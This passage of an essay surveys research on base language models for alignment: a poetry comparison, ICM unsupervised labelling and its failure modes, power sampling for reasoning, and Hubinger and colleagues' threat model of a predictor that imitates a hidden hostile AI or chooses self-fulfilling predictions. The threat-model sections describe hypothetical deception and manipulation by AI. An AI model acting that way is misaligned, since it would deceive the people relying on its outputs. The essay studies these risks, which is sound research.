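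In the poetry test, people compared four-line poems by the 70B base model and two tuned models. The base model wrote the most original poem on each of the four topics, but it never wrote the most pleasant one and wrote people's favourite on only one topic. Its poems usually ranked low for preference, with a median of 10.5 out of 15. Four topics is a very small sample, but the pattern suits Loom, where a user can discard the poor poems and keep the surprising one.

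### Labelling data without human labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used base models for something closer to alignment. Developers usually train assistants on human judgements, which become less reliable as tasks get harder. Wen and colleagues' algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), instead has a base model label examples, then trains it on those labels. They started with truly untuned models, namely two sizes of Llama 3.1 and the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic has not released.

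ICM looks for labels that fit together. It scores a set of labels D with

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label and I(D) counts contradictions. The sum is high when the model can guess each label from the rest. The weight α usually starts at 50. The search goes as follows.

1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random. Repair any contradictions.
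2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled. The search can also return to an example it has labelled before.
3. Put the other labelled examples in the prompt, and give the new one whichever label the base model finds more probable.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try each consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the highest score.
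5. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep the set anyway with probability exp(Δ/T).
6. Lower T and repeat from step 2.

T is a temperature for the search, not for generating text. It starts at 10 and falls to about 1.8 by the hundredth step. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the start and a 33% chance at the hundredth step. This lets the search escape from a bad start before it becomes stricter about keeping such changes.

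Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
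| false, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The sensible labels in the first row score higher than the muddled ones in the second. But labeling everything true scores highest, because identical labels are easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is too small to offset this. (The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.) Step 4 therefore repairs contradictions directly instead of relying on the score. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules on one of their tasks, the labels almost always collapsed in this way.

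The next table shows how accurate Llama models were after training on labels from different sources. The reference labels are the benchmark's own answers, except in the third row, where they come from individual human raters.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
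| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

People got only about 60% on the last task, so ICM brought out an ability that human labels could not have taught. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet's base version, and then an assistant. Another Anthropic reward model scored this assistant about as well overall as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code.

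People still supplied the goal by writing the question and the rules about contradictions. The search procedure, ICM, then found labels, but only for concepts the base model already had. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an undisclosed preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

#### When the most coherent answer is not the true one

In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this kind of method under harder conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, again on untuned Llama 3.1 models. In place of ICM, they had a model repeatedly relabel examples using its own earlier answers, which takes less compute and gives similarly accurate labels. They also tested methods for identifying truth in a model's activations.

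None of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested was reliable. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods instead sorted the statements by political leaning, which was more prominent to the model. Methods also did worse when a character in the prompt agreed with a wrong solution, or when nearly all the training examples had the same label. Another test mixed mathematics with political opinions, and a good method should be confident only about the mathematics. Combining several methods helped only partly.

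*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats ICM, debate between models and similar techniques as searches for the behaviour that is most probable as a whole under a pretrained model. A model trained on a great deal of human text is a good guide to what is coherent. But a widely shared mistake is also coherent, so the theory is compatible with the failures that Canavan and colleagues reported.

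### Better reasoning from sampling alone

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models much better at mathematics. Karan and Du asked in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) whether a base model could do as well without this training if a program chose more carefully among its outputs. Their method, power sampling, draws whole texts with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the base model's probability for text x. With α at 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

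Lowering the temperature does something different, because it sharpens each token separately. Suppose a solution can begin with "Factor", with a probability of 0.4 and only one way to continue, or with "Expand", with a probability of 0.6 and three equally likely ways to continue. With α at 2, the weights are

- Factor: 0.4² = 0.16
- Expand: 3 × 0.2² = 0.12

so power sampling starts with "Factor" 57% of the time. The matching temperature of 0.5 compares 0.4² with 0.6², and starts with "Factor" only 31% of the time.

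Calculating p(x)^α for every possible text is infeasible, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program generates 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after that point. The chance that it keeps the rewrite depends on the probabilities the base model assigns to the old and new versions. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next 192 tokens. On a typical mathematics problem, this uses 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

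| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

Power sampling scored text by the model's own probability, without access to the correct answers. It nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, though the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lowering the temperature, an existing technique, supplied 19 of the 25 points gained on mathematics. Karan and Du also report large gains for a third "base" model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but it had already been instruction-tuned.

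Later work made the method more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, and ran 7 to 40 times faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on points where the model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain, since rewriting a nearly certain passage wastes computation.

Power sampling did much less well in an October 2026 replication. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used newer base models and added problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Its ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6, so power sampling had less room to improve on it.

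| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

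The tuned models did better in every comparison. On the AIME problems, power sampling also produced more answers that kept repeating themselves or never reached a conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the training had added. They let Qwen3-4B's base version write solutions, but inserted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These insertions, at about 4% of tokens, recovered 90.5% of the improvement on AIME. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model with insertions solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

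So the base model could write most of a good solution but often went in the wrong direction at a few important points. The trained model acted like a Loom user, adding a little text where it changed the solution's direction. A person would need to know a good deal of mathematics to do the same.

### Are these results useful for alignment?

ICM has the strongest claim because it addresses the problem of training models on work that people can't judge. But in its most ambitious test, Wen and colleagues used the base model's labels to help build an assistant, which cyborgism was meant to avoid. They also say that people must still check whether a model has understood an instruction as intended. Canavan and colleagues include vague conceptual research questions among the tasks on which a method might give confident but worthless answers, and much alignment research consists of such questions.

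Predictors could also help researchers choose what to work on. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tests whether models can predict which of two research ideas will get better results. An answer counts only if the model picks the right idea whichever order the two are shown in, so random guessing scores 25%. Before training on this task, Qwen3-8B scored 25.3% and a Llama 3 model scored 30.0%. After training, one model reached 67.5% on a separate dataset. Qwen3-8B and the Llama 3 model may already have been tuned as assistants, so this isn't a clean test of base models. Still, their low scores suggest that success on BrainBench wouldn't carry over to judging research plans without further work.

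None of these tests covers what janus valued most, which was help with forming new concepts. Testing that would require something like the trial of Loom users described earlier.

### When a program supplies the goal

In *Cyborgism*, the human is the only source of goals. In ICM and power sampling, a program steers the model instead, so the system as a whole is different even though the base model is the same.

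Power sampling picks early outputs that make later ones easier to predict, so it isn't myopic. It starts with "Factor" more often than the base model does because the text after that word is certain. Karan and Du describe this as an "implicit bias towards planning for future high likelihood tokens".

This is a very weak kind of agency. The program looks ahead only within one piece of text, at most 3,072 tokens long in Karan and Du's experiments, and it gets no information about what happens to the reader. But it shows that people can take a model that doesn't select outputs for their later effects and build a system that does. If someone replaced the model's probability with a score for profit or persuasion, the same search would select for that instead. So a claim that a base model has no goals doesn't cover the software around it.

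### Goal-directed characters

A base model can also write goal-directed text without any search, by predicting someone who has a goal. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B's base version solved 30% of the AIME math problems at least once in 16 attempts, with answers averaging about 3,200 tokens. To solve one, the model has to produce text that stays on the same problem through many steps. They cite earlier studies in which base models already went back and checked their work. In their own tests, the base model did this less than the trained one, using the word "Wait" 0.3 times per answer compared with 5.7.

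A prompt can make a base model respond as a more general character, such as an assistant. Wen and colleagues used a prompt written at Anthropic that does this without any training, but the prompted model's accuracy on their tasks was often no better than guessing.

Evidence about dangerous characters is harder to interpret. GPT-4 base gave motives for its nuclear strikes in Rivera and colleagues' wargame, but it may have chosen the strikes at random. GPT-3 characters worked out that something was generating their world, but janus's selection of branches shaped those characters. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, text-davinci-002 finished an article about AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". They point out that this was a tuned model, and the tuning may have taught it to describe itself that way.

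These cases suggest that base models write characters who state goals and pursue them for the length of a document. The cases don't show that the network itself has goals, or that a character would carry a plan from one document to the next. Some of this behaviour may come from the assistant text in newer models' training data.

### When the likeliest author is a dangerous AI

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a perfect predictor could be deadly even if it has no hostile aims and isn't superintelligent, because the most likely author of a requested text may be a hostile superintelligence. They compare the predictor to a human researcher doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence, who shouldn't be trusted either.

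The danger grows with the quality of the work requested. A record of an extremely strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. A future model may similarly predict that a brilliant alignment paper almost certainly came from an AI.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the secret existence of a hostile AI that could fake any document. If people have a 1 in 10 chance of producing the requested research by the stated date, the odds are about 100 to 1 that people wrote it. If they have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the AI did. A request for a complete solution to alignment by next year could fall into the second case.

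Predicting the future is therefore safe if hostile AI is unlikely to appear and dangerous if it is likely, so on its own the method works only in cases where people would have been safe anyway.

#### Careful conditioning

Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping a human author likely with prompts that describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make AI chips, leaving researchers decades to work without competition from AI. Their scenarios include a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survive. The event can be undesirable as long as it is plausible to the model.

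Such prompts can make new AI systems unlikely, but they can't rule out one that already exists and has faked the evidence. In the example above, a hidden AI would be a better explanation than any scenario with a probability below 1 in 1,000. Training only on older text lowers that threshold, because text from before 2016, for example, contains less evidence that a hidden superintelligence could exist, but it also excludes the newest data.

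Another option is to ask for many small pieces of research, each of which people could plausibly finish soon. But if each request has an independent 1% chance of producing a hostile AI's text, 100 requests have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. The pieces also can't build on one another much, because a prompt containing a year of research that appeared overnight is strong evidence that an AI was involved.

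Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model would learn never to predict an AI author. They would have to catch nearly all of it, and a hostile system could still get people to write text that served its goals. Refusals by newer base models suggest that this option has become harder since 2023.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that careful conditioning can raise the limit of safe requests from what an ordinary person could write to what the best imaginable group of people could write. Beyond that limit, conditioning stops working because a human author is no longer plausible. They think work within the limit could still be valuable if people used it to solve alignment before more powerful systems arrived.

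#### Predictions that make themselves true

Another hazard arises even without a hostile AI. Suppose investors rely on a model that predicts share prices. If it predicts a fall, they sell and the price falls, but a predicted rise might have come true in the same way. A model that accounts for its own influence can then select among accurate predictions, and it can have the most confidence in those that make the world more predictable. Hubinger and colleagues note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones, so predictability is a poor measure of how good a world is.

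A myopic model could still take its influence into account, because a single prediction can affect its own accuracy. Training neither rewarded nor penalised the model for considering this influence, so its behaviour once people act on its predictions depends on how it generalises.

One proposed remedy is to have people commit to ignoring the prediction if a random number comes up a certain way, then ask the model what happens in that case. The prediction can't influence a world in which nobody reads it. But other AI systems in that world might still anticipate the prediction and act on it, so Hubinger and colleagues think the prompt probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI at all, not just no hostile AI.

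High scores on BrainBench or MATH-500 don't bear on any of this. Both cover tasks that people can already do or check, so a human author is always plausible. A more relevant test would adapt the method janus used to identify Gwern. A researcher could give a base model research of increasing quality, add "This article was written by", and measure how much probability the model gives to an AI author. Anyone can run this test on open-weight models, but only their developers can run it on the strongest base models, where the result matters most. The test would also miss a hostile AI posing as a human, because such an AI would not write under its own name.
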